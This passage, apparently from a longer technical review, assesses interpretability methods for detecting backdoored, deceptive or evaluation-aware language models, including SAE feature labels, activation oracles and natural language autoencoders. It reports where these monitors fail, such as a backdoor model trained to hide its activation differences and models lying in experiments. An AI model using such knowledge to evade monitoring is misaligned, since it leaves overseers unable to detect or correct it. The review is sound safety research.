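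Anything dangerous that gets into the trusted set counts as normal. Keenan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier by adding backdoored images to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of it, the AUROC of their basic method fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect. The method can evidently tolerate a few bad examples, but a habit that appears in most of the trusted set would be much harder to detect.

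In Christiano's proposal, the investigator allows for some contamination by assuming that bad reasons account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the trusted behaviour. A new case raises an alarm if its explanation depends on reasons that together account for no more than that share, since these might be the bad ones. This causes more false alarms. If $\varepsilon$ were 1%, a harmless reason behind 0.5% of the trusted behaviour would look just as suspicious as tampering.

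Anomaly detection would not be enough to catch a model that was scheming throughout its training. Such a model might give honest answers and later betray its developers for the same general reason, which is that both help it gain power. A detector could catch the betrayal only by using a narrower description of the reason, such as the model's belief that it can now succeed, but narrower descriptions also make harmless cases look new more often.

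### An earlier model as the reference

Another option is to compare a model with an earlier version of itself or with a related public model. The investigator looks for differences between the two and does not have to vouch for every example. Software testers do something similar in regression testing, where an older version of a program serves as a derived oracle.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai take a public model they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This removes most of the routine differences between the two models. The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the public model probably doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the activations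 still differ.

In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter in general did not trigger this behaviour, but they still ranked first among the 518 groups of prompts. An investigator could therefore have found the subject of the backdoor without guessing it. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the suspect model to hide the difference, this group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

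The results were weaker for a behaviour that nobody had planted. Prompts about sensitive Chinese politics stood out only moderately on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and hardly at all on a DeepSeek model. A trigger such as a random string of characters would also be hard to find, because it has no related subjects that an ordinary prompt might touch on. Something always ranks first, so the ranking alone does not show whether the suspect model has a hidden behaviour.

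Developers intend most of the differences between two versions of a model. Haselhorst and colleagues expect any two separately trained models to differ somewhat on harmful requests, because they refuse in different ways. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for new behaviours in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. On 13 models with backdoors, it flagged between 44% and 100% of the responses to a trigger, with a false positive rate below 1.2%. It also flagged between 36% and 95% of cases in which a model met material that its developers had deliberately trained it to forget. Regression testers also have to separate new bugs from intended changes, but they can usually ask a programmer what the new version is supposed to do.

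Both methods can also miss a harmful habit that the earlier model already had, or that both models learned from the same training data, because the two models' activations may not differ. Haselhorst and colleagues' method would also miss a habit that appears in ordinary conversations, because the public model would learn to copy it.

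## Automatic labels for features

An anomaly detector can flag an unfamiliar feature, but someone still has to work out what it means. Nobody could do this by hand for a million features, so researchers have a language model write a short label for each one. An investigator could then check the labels for anything alarming, without deciding in advance which concepts the dictionary should contain.

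### Writing and scoring a label

Researchers at OpenAI introduced the usual procedure for single neurons in 2023, and others soon applied it to SAE features:

1. Run the model and the SAE on a few million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, collect the passages on which it is most active, often with some on which it is only weakly active.
3. Show these passages to a language model and ask what they have in common. The answer becomes the feature's label.
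4. Give the label and some further passages to a second language model, without the activations, and ask it to predict where the feature is active. The accuracy of its predictions is the label's score.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on passages about melons that sell for $600 and about a record for eating watermelon in one sitting. A labeller might reasonably call it "watermelon", and the second model would then predict that the feature is active wherever watermelon comes up.

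There are several ways to score a label. In simulation, the second model predicts an activation $\hat a_t$ for every token $t$, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true activations $a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

In detection, the second model only has to decide whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In "fuzzing", which has little to do with fuzzing software, the model sees certain tokens highlighted and decides whether the label describes them. A fourth score, purity, measures whether the feature's strongest activations all fall on passages that fit the label.

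### From a label to an alarm

None of these steps determines whether a feature is dangerous. A label describes a candidate without showing that anything has gone wrong, so it is more like a stack trace than a crash. To use labels as an oracle, a person has to search them for words such as "deception", or a language model has to pick out the ones that sound alarming. Either way, someone supplies a concept of danger in the search term or the prompt. This makes the step as circular as a deception probe, even if the dictionary doesn't depend on such a concept.

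The best-known safety-related features come from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. They couldn't inspect so many, so they mostly started from a topic, such as AIs pretending to be good. They wrote prompts about it, sometimes with Claude's help, and kept the features that were active on all of these prompts but not on contrasting ones. The automatic labels then let them quickly see what each feature was about.

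This directed search shows that a dictionary can contain features related to deception, but it doesn't show how many false alarms reading through all the labels would produce.

### Alarming labels on harmless features

Templeton and colleagues found features for treacherous turns, for biding time and hiding strength, and for secrecy. The passages that most activated these features were about people and companies, although the labels sound like the thoughts of a scheming machine. The passages for treacherous turns included descriptions of a firm that pulls a bait-and-switch in a takeover, a platform that introduces advertisements once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise after getting a confession. One of the passages for biding time described a character who waits almost ten years for revenge.

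A language model trained on many stories of betrayal needs such concepts to predict what comes next in a novel or a news story, so Templeton and colleagues think nobody should be surprised that these features exist. They distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. The label is evidence only that the model knows about lies. They also found that strengthening the secrecy feature made Claude plan to lie, but this doesn't show that Claude uses the feature to lie in normal conversation.

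Such a feature would be more worrying if it were active while the model talked about itself. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude questions such as how it felt, and set aside features that were also active on a question about the weather. One of the remaining features represented AI becoming self-aware, escaping human control and threatening humanity. They warn that this does not imply malicious goals, because the feature might be active when the model explains that its developers trained it to be harmless.

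If one label in a thousand sounded alarming in the invented dictionary of a million features, the list of alarming labels would have 1,000 entries. Even if it included all 50 dangerous features, its precision would be only 5%. Many of the labels might also be nearly identical. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one explanation can fit many features, so a label can be accurate without identifying the feature it belongs to. An investigator who found 40 features labelled "deception" would have to examine the passages and effects of each one.

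### Bland labels on features that matter

Searching by label can also miss relevant features. In another experiment, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. Claude replied that it had, which was false because a model of this kind cannot delete a word from its context. They looked at the features active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. The passages that activated it most described characters in a quandary. Strengthening this feature made Claude reveal the word and admit that it couldn't forget. A search of the labels for "deception" would have missed it. Templeton and colleagues found it because they already knew that the reply was false and where to look.

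DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested labels more directly. They put 38 models in a situation where lying helped them reach a goal, and models from every family lied. In the models they had SAEs for, features automatically labeled "deception" were rarely active during the lies. In a second test, about insider trading, the researchers ignored the labels and found that overall patterns of SAE activation separated deceptive answers from compliant ones, although the patterns may reflect some difference other than deception itself. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they judged the separation from plots, so there is no recall or false-positive rate to compare with a probe's.

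Some important features can't be labelled. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The defence is designed to choose features without using their labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, the top-ranked feature was often active on text about free speech and freedom of assembly, which seems relevant, but the next had no discernible pattern. Many of the chosen features were also less active than usual during a jailbreak. A label describes the text on which a feature is active, so it wouldn't show that a drop in activity is the warning sign.

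### Texts that a label should cover

A label can correctly describe every passage in its sample and still be misleading, because the feature may be inactive on other passages that fit the description. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the share of similar texts that activate it. To measure it, they collected 15 passages that activated a feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones like them. They didn't include a label in the prompt, since in early trials labels made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

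This test was applied to an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. An investigator who monitored a well-labelled "deception" feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less would miss at least four out of five cases.

Human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Flaws in the new passages therefore do not explain the failures.

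One known cause is that a feature for a broad concept can be inactive where a narrower feature responds instead. For example, a feature for mathematics might not respond to algebra if algebra has its own feature. Larger dictionaries have more narrow features, which may be why average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. This creates a tradeoff for an undirected search, because a larger dictionary is also more likely to include a rare concept.

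These figures may be too optimistic for rare features. Tian and colleagues tested only features that were active in at least 15 passages from two million tokens of text, and dropped those that were inactive on shortened versions of the same passages. These two filters removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs. A feature with a rare trigger might be active in too few passages for a labeller to work with. Labels also depend on the choice of text. Templeton and colleagues' collection contained no text in the dialogue format people use with Claude, so a feature specific to Claude's own lies might have got its label from an unrelated web page.

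### What a high score is worth

Trusting only labels with high scores may not keep out bad ones, because a high score can have little to do with the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 runs of the marking test stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. The runs covered 500 features of GPT-2 small, and each had 20 passages on which the feature was active and five on which it was not. The active passages were 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation was on the ninth token, because the software had centred the passage on it. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that read the label.

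The runs do not record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. When he placed the marks in the inactive passages at random, the rule still scored 0.880, but it no longer won on clearly more than half of the runs. Another rule, which only counted the marks, scored 0.969.

None of this shows that the language models used the shortcut. Chen also ran a simulation test on passages cut at random places, which removes the clue about position. A commercial model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 with the real labels and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels between features, so the model was using the labels. Its scores also ranked the features in much the same order as they did on Neuronpedia's passages. Still, a score means little until someone compares it with the score of the best rule that ignores the label.

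Chance plays a large part as well. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the pipeline at a time and measured how consistently features kept their scores. Their measure is the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in the same feature's score when the pipeline changes. A value near 1 means that the scores are reliable, and a value near 0, or slightly below it, means that they are mostly noise. These are the results for Apertus-8B, the larger of their two models:

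| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Marking test | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random sample of passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Scores can reasonably depend on the kind of text, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But they should change very little between samples of passages from the same collection, and in fact they changed so much that they were almost useless for telling features apart. For every score except the marking test, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets would, or less. An investigator who kept only the highest-scoring features could therefore miss a dangerous one by chance.

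The values may be low partly because the features don't differ much, and van der Ben and colleagues used at most 267 features per test and a single model to score them. The labels themselves changed much less than the scores, according to automatic measures of similarity. A list of alarming labels might therefore change less than a list of the best-scoring ones.

Feature labels can score well even when the model is untrained. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on models with random weights. In many settings, the labels for the resulting features scored about as well as those for trained models. Like the sentiment probes on randomised copies of BERT, these features may track something real in the text without being something the model has learned.

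### When people check the labels

Human experts find fewer good labels than the scores suggest. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assessed labels from three language models for each of the 16,384 features in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Three experts judged around a hundred features each by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The labels explained between 45% and 51% of the features well. The most common problem, affecting 43% to 46% of features, was that the passages where a feature was active had no coherent pattern, which better labelling would not fix.

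These percentages are rough, because the classifier agreed poorly with a reference set of 233 features that one of the researchers had labelled with help from an AI model. On the same reference set, a rule that used fixed score thresholds instead of human judgement passed 58% of the incoherent features as well explained. If the label on one of those features mentioned deception, the investigator would get a false alarm from a label that seemed reliable.

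Some faults show up only when someone compares two features. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a second feature. The second feature's label was accurate, and neither feature looked wrong on its own. If a dictionary split deception this arbitrarily, an investigator who found one of the features could wrongly believe it covered the whole concept.

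### Features that vanish on retraining

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, so a different random seed can give a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in a dictionary of about 131,000 for one layer of Llama 3 8B. They suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

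*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for GPT-2 with a dictionary an eighth of that size. The team trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seeds and counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

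The unstable features look mostly unimportant. Their labels tend to describe fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them hardly affects GPT-2's predictions. An investigator could therefore retrain the SAE a few times and discard the features that did not reappear, which would probably remove many false alarms. But this could also discard a feature for a backdoor triggered by an odd string of characters, which might be of the same kind. It would rarely be active, its label would describe a fragment of text, and removing it would not affect predictions on ordinary passages.

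Searching several dictionaries would reduce such misses but take much more work. If a feature has a 5% chance of appearing in each dictionary, the chance of finding it in at least one of $k$ dictionaries is $1-0.95^k$, so an investigator would have to train and label 59 dictionaries to have a 95% chance of finding it. There may be a way that takes less work, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different dictionaries together occupy much the same region of activation space. A probe or an anomaly detector could use that region without depending on any single feature, but the investigator would then have no label to read.

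### Discovering unknown concepts

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for searching with SAEs. They accept that SAEs do no better than simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they want. On 113 classification tasks, for instance, classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform those trained on the raw activations. They argue that SAEs are much better suited to discovering unknown concepts, because an SAE's dictionary lists many precise concepts that nobody had to specify.

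By this argument, searching the labels for "deception" is a poor use of an SAE because it starts from a known concept. An SAE is better used to find out what a model is doing when nobody has a hypothesis. Peng and colleagues cite a model that wrote a couplet rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the second line in advance, and further experiments confirmed it. The "rabbit" label was informative because the researchers were looking at that particular moment, and a search for alarming labels would have missed it.

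In their other main example, the researchers look for concepts that predict how many people click on a news headline. They first select the SAE features that predict clicks and only then have a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, and human raters found them more helpful. A similar study of preference data for training chatbots found that people often preferred toxic answers. Researchers could have found this safety problem without suspecting it beforehand.

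The two studies used clicks and preferences, rather than labels, to decide which features mattered. These played the role of a crash by marking certain texts as interesting, whatever the reason. A search for dangerous cognition has no such record for a threat that nobody has seen yet. When investigators have a suspicious moment to examine, such as Claude's false reply about forgetting a word, labels can help them understand it. Otherwise, they have to rely on labels to find suspicious behavior, which is the task labels are worst at.

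Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable features do little harm in discovery, because researchers can check a concept once they know its name. If a label suggests that surprising headlines get more clicks, they can mark which headlines are surprising and count the clicks, without using the SAE again. These checks remove false alarms, but they cannot recover a feature that researchers overlooked because of its label. They are also harder to do for deception, since Smith and colleagues found that nobody yet has reliable labels for strategic deception.

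Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer to a question, even if the concept itself is familiar. Their example is someone who knows what surprise is but not that it predicts clicks. They also define a concept by its description in ordinary language, so a discovery has to be something the labeller can put into words. A label could therefore reveal an unexpected combination of familiar ideas, such as a feature for flattery that is active whenever a model writes a safety report. A strategy with no human counterpart would be harder to describe, and the labeller would probably use the nearest familiar phrase or a vague one.

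*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and proposes inventing words for the ones people lack. A new word would at least keep a labeller from forcing a strange feature into a familiar category. But it would not alarm anyone who hadn't yet learned its meaning, so an investigator would still need another reason to look at the feature.

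## Models that describe activations in plain text

An activation reader is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain text. It works from the activation itself, whereas a labeller sees the passages on which a feature is active and has to guess what they have in common. An activation reader might therefore report what a model is representing at a particular moment without a dictionary of features. The two main designs are activation oracles, which answer an investigator's questions, and natural language autoencoders, which write a description without being asked a question.

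### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model they want to study. They give the copy a prompt that contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a placeholder for each activation the question is about. After the copy's second layer, they add the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

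$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The copy then processes the altered prompt as usual and writes an answer. To make these answers accurate, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned it on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a model's instructions, such as what tone it should take, with activations from a conversation in which it followed them;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true;
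- requests to reproduce up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the activations.

The researchers knew the right answer to every training question. They then asked the oracle about things its training had not covered. One test used models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading the models' internals.

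An activation oracle answers any question about a model's activations, but its training doesn't specify which answers count as failures, so it isn't a test oracle despite its name. An investigator could make it one by asking "Is the model deceiving the user?" and treating "yes" as an alarm. This would work much like a deception probe, with a question in place of the labelled examples, and would be just as circular.

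Activation oracles might also be unreliable. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes tests of the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models. Their answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when pressed for specifics, they confidently made things up. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Many apparent successes were paraphrases of the surrounding text, which give no new information to an investigator who already has the transcript. An oracle can roughly infer that text because most of its training consists of predicting nearby tokens.

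### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a design from Anthropic that does not need questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation $R(z)$ without seeing the original. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two activations:

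$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from its description, the description must contain much of the same information. The training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at random points and lists what a language model would have to be thinking about there to predict the next words. In practice, these lists are summaries of the text. The verbaliser learns to write the summary from the activation at the break, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
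2. **Joint training.** The verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that give a small error. A penalty keeps its style close to that of the summaries. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal{L}/\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2$, where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

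The loss doesn't require a description to be true or readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the score went up. The finished NLAs write English, and translating their descriptions into French hardly lowers the score, so little information seems to be hidden in their exact wording.

These models take a lot of compute to run because they use about 500 tokens to describe each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

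### Testing for unspoken evaluation awareness

An NLA would be most useful if it could reveal thoughts that a model doesn't write down. The main test case is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may lead it to behave better than it otherwise would. Developers usually look for this in the model's written reasoning, but that can miss it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.5 brought up the subject unprompted 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%.

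Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model grader then checked whether each description referred to a test or benchmark. If the grader flagged any of the 50, the transcript counted as evaluation-aware. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97%.

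In one transcript, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer and declined, without mentioning any suspicion of a test. One of the NLA's descriptions read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe whether Claude really believed this. The researchers therefore made three changes that ought to raise or lower such a belief, and checked whether the flag rate moved with it:

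- **Evaluations or real use.** The flag rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being in a test. Among 50 internal coding transcripts from real use, the method flagged two (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** Adding a direction associated with being in a test raised the flag rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
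- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The flag rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something related to testing, but much weaker evidence about any single transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the flag rate only to compare evaluations or conditions.

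### One token flags the whole transcript

The any-of-50 rule, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call arbitrary, greatly multiplies false alarms. If the chance of wrongly flagging a description is $q$, and errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless transcript is

$$1-(1-q)^{50}.$$

An error rate of 0.1% per description becomes about 5% per transcript, and 1% becomes 39%. The grader's 97% agreement with people would allow it to wrongly flag 3% of harmless descriptions, and at that rate it would flag 78% of harmless transcripts. The observed rate of 4% per transcript implies an error rate of only about 0.08% per description, so the grader must be far more accurate on ordinary coding work than the agreement figure guarantees.

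Fifty transcripts are too few to measure the false-positive rate well. With two of the fifty flagged, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a flag rate of 6% would be hard to distinguish from real use. Even if the true rate is 4%, a search of a million harmless transcripts would produce 40,000 false alarms.

Requiring two flagged tokens would reduce the rate from 4% to about 0.08% if errors were independent, but they probably aren't. A conversation about designing evaluations is likely to produce many descriptions that mention evaluations, so both of the flagged coding transcripts might well still have been flagged. Those descriptions may be accurate about the topic without revealing anything about Claude's own situation, like the feature for lying that is active on a novel with a lying character.

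A stricter rule would also miss more cases. If awareness showed up at 1% of a transcript's tokens, a sample of 50 would include at least one such token 39% of the time, but two or more only 9% of the time. Sparse sampling caused misses in the blackmail evaluation, where Claude stated its suspicion of a test more often than the NLA method flagged it. The sampled tokens usually fell outside the short stretch where Claude stated this suspicion. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to that stretch showed no awareness, so sampling was not the only problem.

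### A model with a known answer

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism to supply the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model further to add the symbol itself, without discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The symbol served as a label for each response.

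Donnelly and colleagues tested activation oracles, ten probes and 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words. All were built for the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. They asked the oracles whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. No method recovered the label reliably, although the model depended on obvious cues. It added the symbol to 91% of its answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but to none of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

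The label's accuracy is limited by the training behind it, and the symbol may partly mean "this looks like an exam". Natural language autoencoders were not tested, so we don't know how well they would do. The oracles' failure is still a warning, because the investigators knew exactly what to ask.

### Confabulation

NLA descriptions often contain false details, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. For example, given a text on Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text and found that broad themes were right more often than specifics. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives the accuracy of that NLA as 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for other details.

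Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore recommend reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to repeated claims, and checking claims against the original text where possible. The any-of-50 rule goes against this advice because a single mention determines the result.

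The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models make more errors. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare each of the NLAs' claims with the text that the target model had read. The text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA gave three names, all wrong. These percentages may slightly overstate the problem, because a correct claim about an unspoken thought would also have no support in the text.

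More training doesn't seem to help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs with the same recipe and found that unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner saw the share of plausible claims fall from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

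Zhang and Turner also tried a warm start in which Claude wrote false statements about each text. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The score may have stayed high partly because Claude still quoted the last word of each text correctly, and the passage about that word contributes most to reconstruction. The experiments used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but they show that a high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that a description is true.

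Joint training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start summary with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, the verbaliser dropped it within the first 12% of training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false claim that varies with the text can survive because it helps show which activation the description belongs to.

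### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a flaw in the method's criterion of success. They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents "the model deciding to soften bad news". The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, someone could delete the part about softening bad news, or replace it with a false account of what the activation does, and the score would barely change. But an investigator looking for dangerous cognition cares most about what the activation does.

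They make the same objection to the evaluation-awareness tests. An activation that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all three changes just as a belief about being in a test would. Rewriting an exam question as a casual request, for instance, also removes its multiple-choice format. The distinction can be fine in the grader's examples, where a description that mentioned "MMLU-style question conventions" counted as awareness but one about a Nigerian exam answer did not.

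Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the distinction on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned each of two descriptions into an activation, and the test selected the description whose activation was closer to the real one. It selected the right description in all 320 comparisons where the alternative described a different activation. When the alternative changed a single claim in the original, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright", the test selected the original only 60.2% of the time. That figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval of 47% to 73% includes the 50% expected by chance.

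The angle between the real activation and the one rebuilt from its description explains why. With the original description, this angle was already about 22 degrees. Making one claim false increased it by an average of 0.06 degrees, while lightly rewording the description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees. The score therefore penalised harmless rewording about 30 times as much as a false claim.

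Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. This is doubtful, since Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from a released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. Some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50% even with a perfect judge. The altered claims were all about the conversation, so the experiment does not show how well the reconstructor would do on claims about a model's plans.

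Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the descriptions were true. He changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that the reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The real share is probably higher, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time.

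### Proposed remedies

Lek and colleagues changed the training signal in a version called Flow-NLA. The ordinary loss depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west with equal probability, and a description correctly rules out north and south. The average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the description gets no reward. In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. Knowing that the activation points east or west helps it do this, so the description is rewarded.

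The table compares it with ordinary NLAs that the same team trained. The last two columns show how often a language model could answer questions about the text, such as its topic or sentiment, from the description alone.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | The same, Flow-NLA | Questions answered correctly, ordinary NLA | The same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
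| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

This is a real improvement at almost no cost in usefulness, but most of the claims are still unsupported.

Dingeto proposes changing the model under study instead of the reader. His method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors during the model's training, which push it to keep chosen facts readable in its activations. A separate probe can then check what a verbaliser claims about those facts. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When an adversary edited the descriptions to make false claims while raising the reconstruction score, the AUROC was 0.95 with RECAP and 0.51 without it. However, RECAP works only for facts chosen before training, which makes it as circular as any other probe.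 Applying it to an existing model, as Dingeto did with Pythia-160M, requires training that model further.

Denamganaï suggests testing NLAs on rival descriptions that differ in one claim, and rewarding them during training for telling such descriptions apart. Neither step would settle which claims about a model's plans are true, because whoever labels the descriptions would already need to know which are true.

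Šekrst and Geld would leave the NLA as it is and restrict what people conclude from it. They recommend separating the part of a description that identifies the activation from the part that explains what it does, and treating the explanation as a hypothesis until an experiment on the model supports it. They would also treat the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for uncheckable ones. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, an investigator would then assume that at least 36% of its broad claims about the model's thinking were wrong. This is a sensible precaution, though claims that are harder to check are not necessarily wrong more often.

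### How the concept of danger returns

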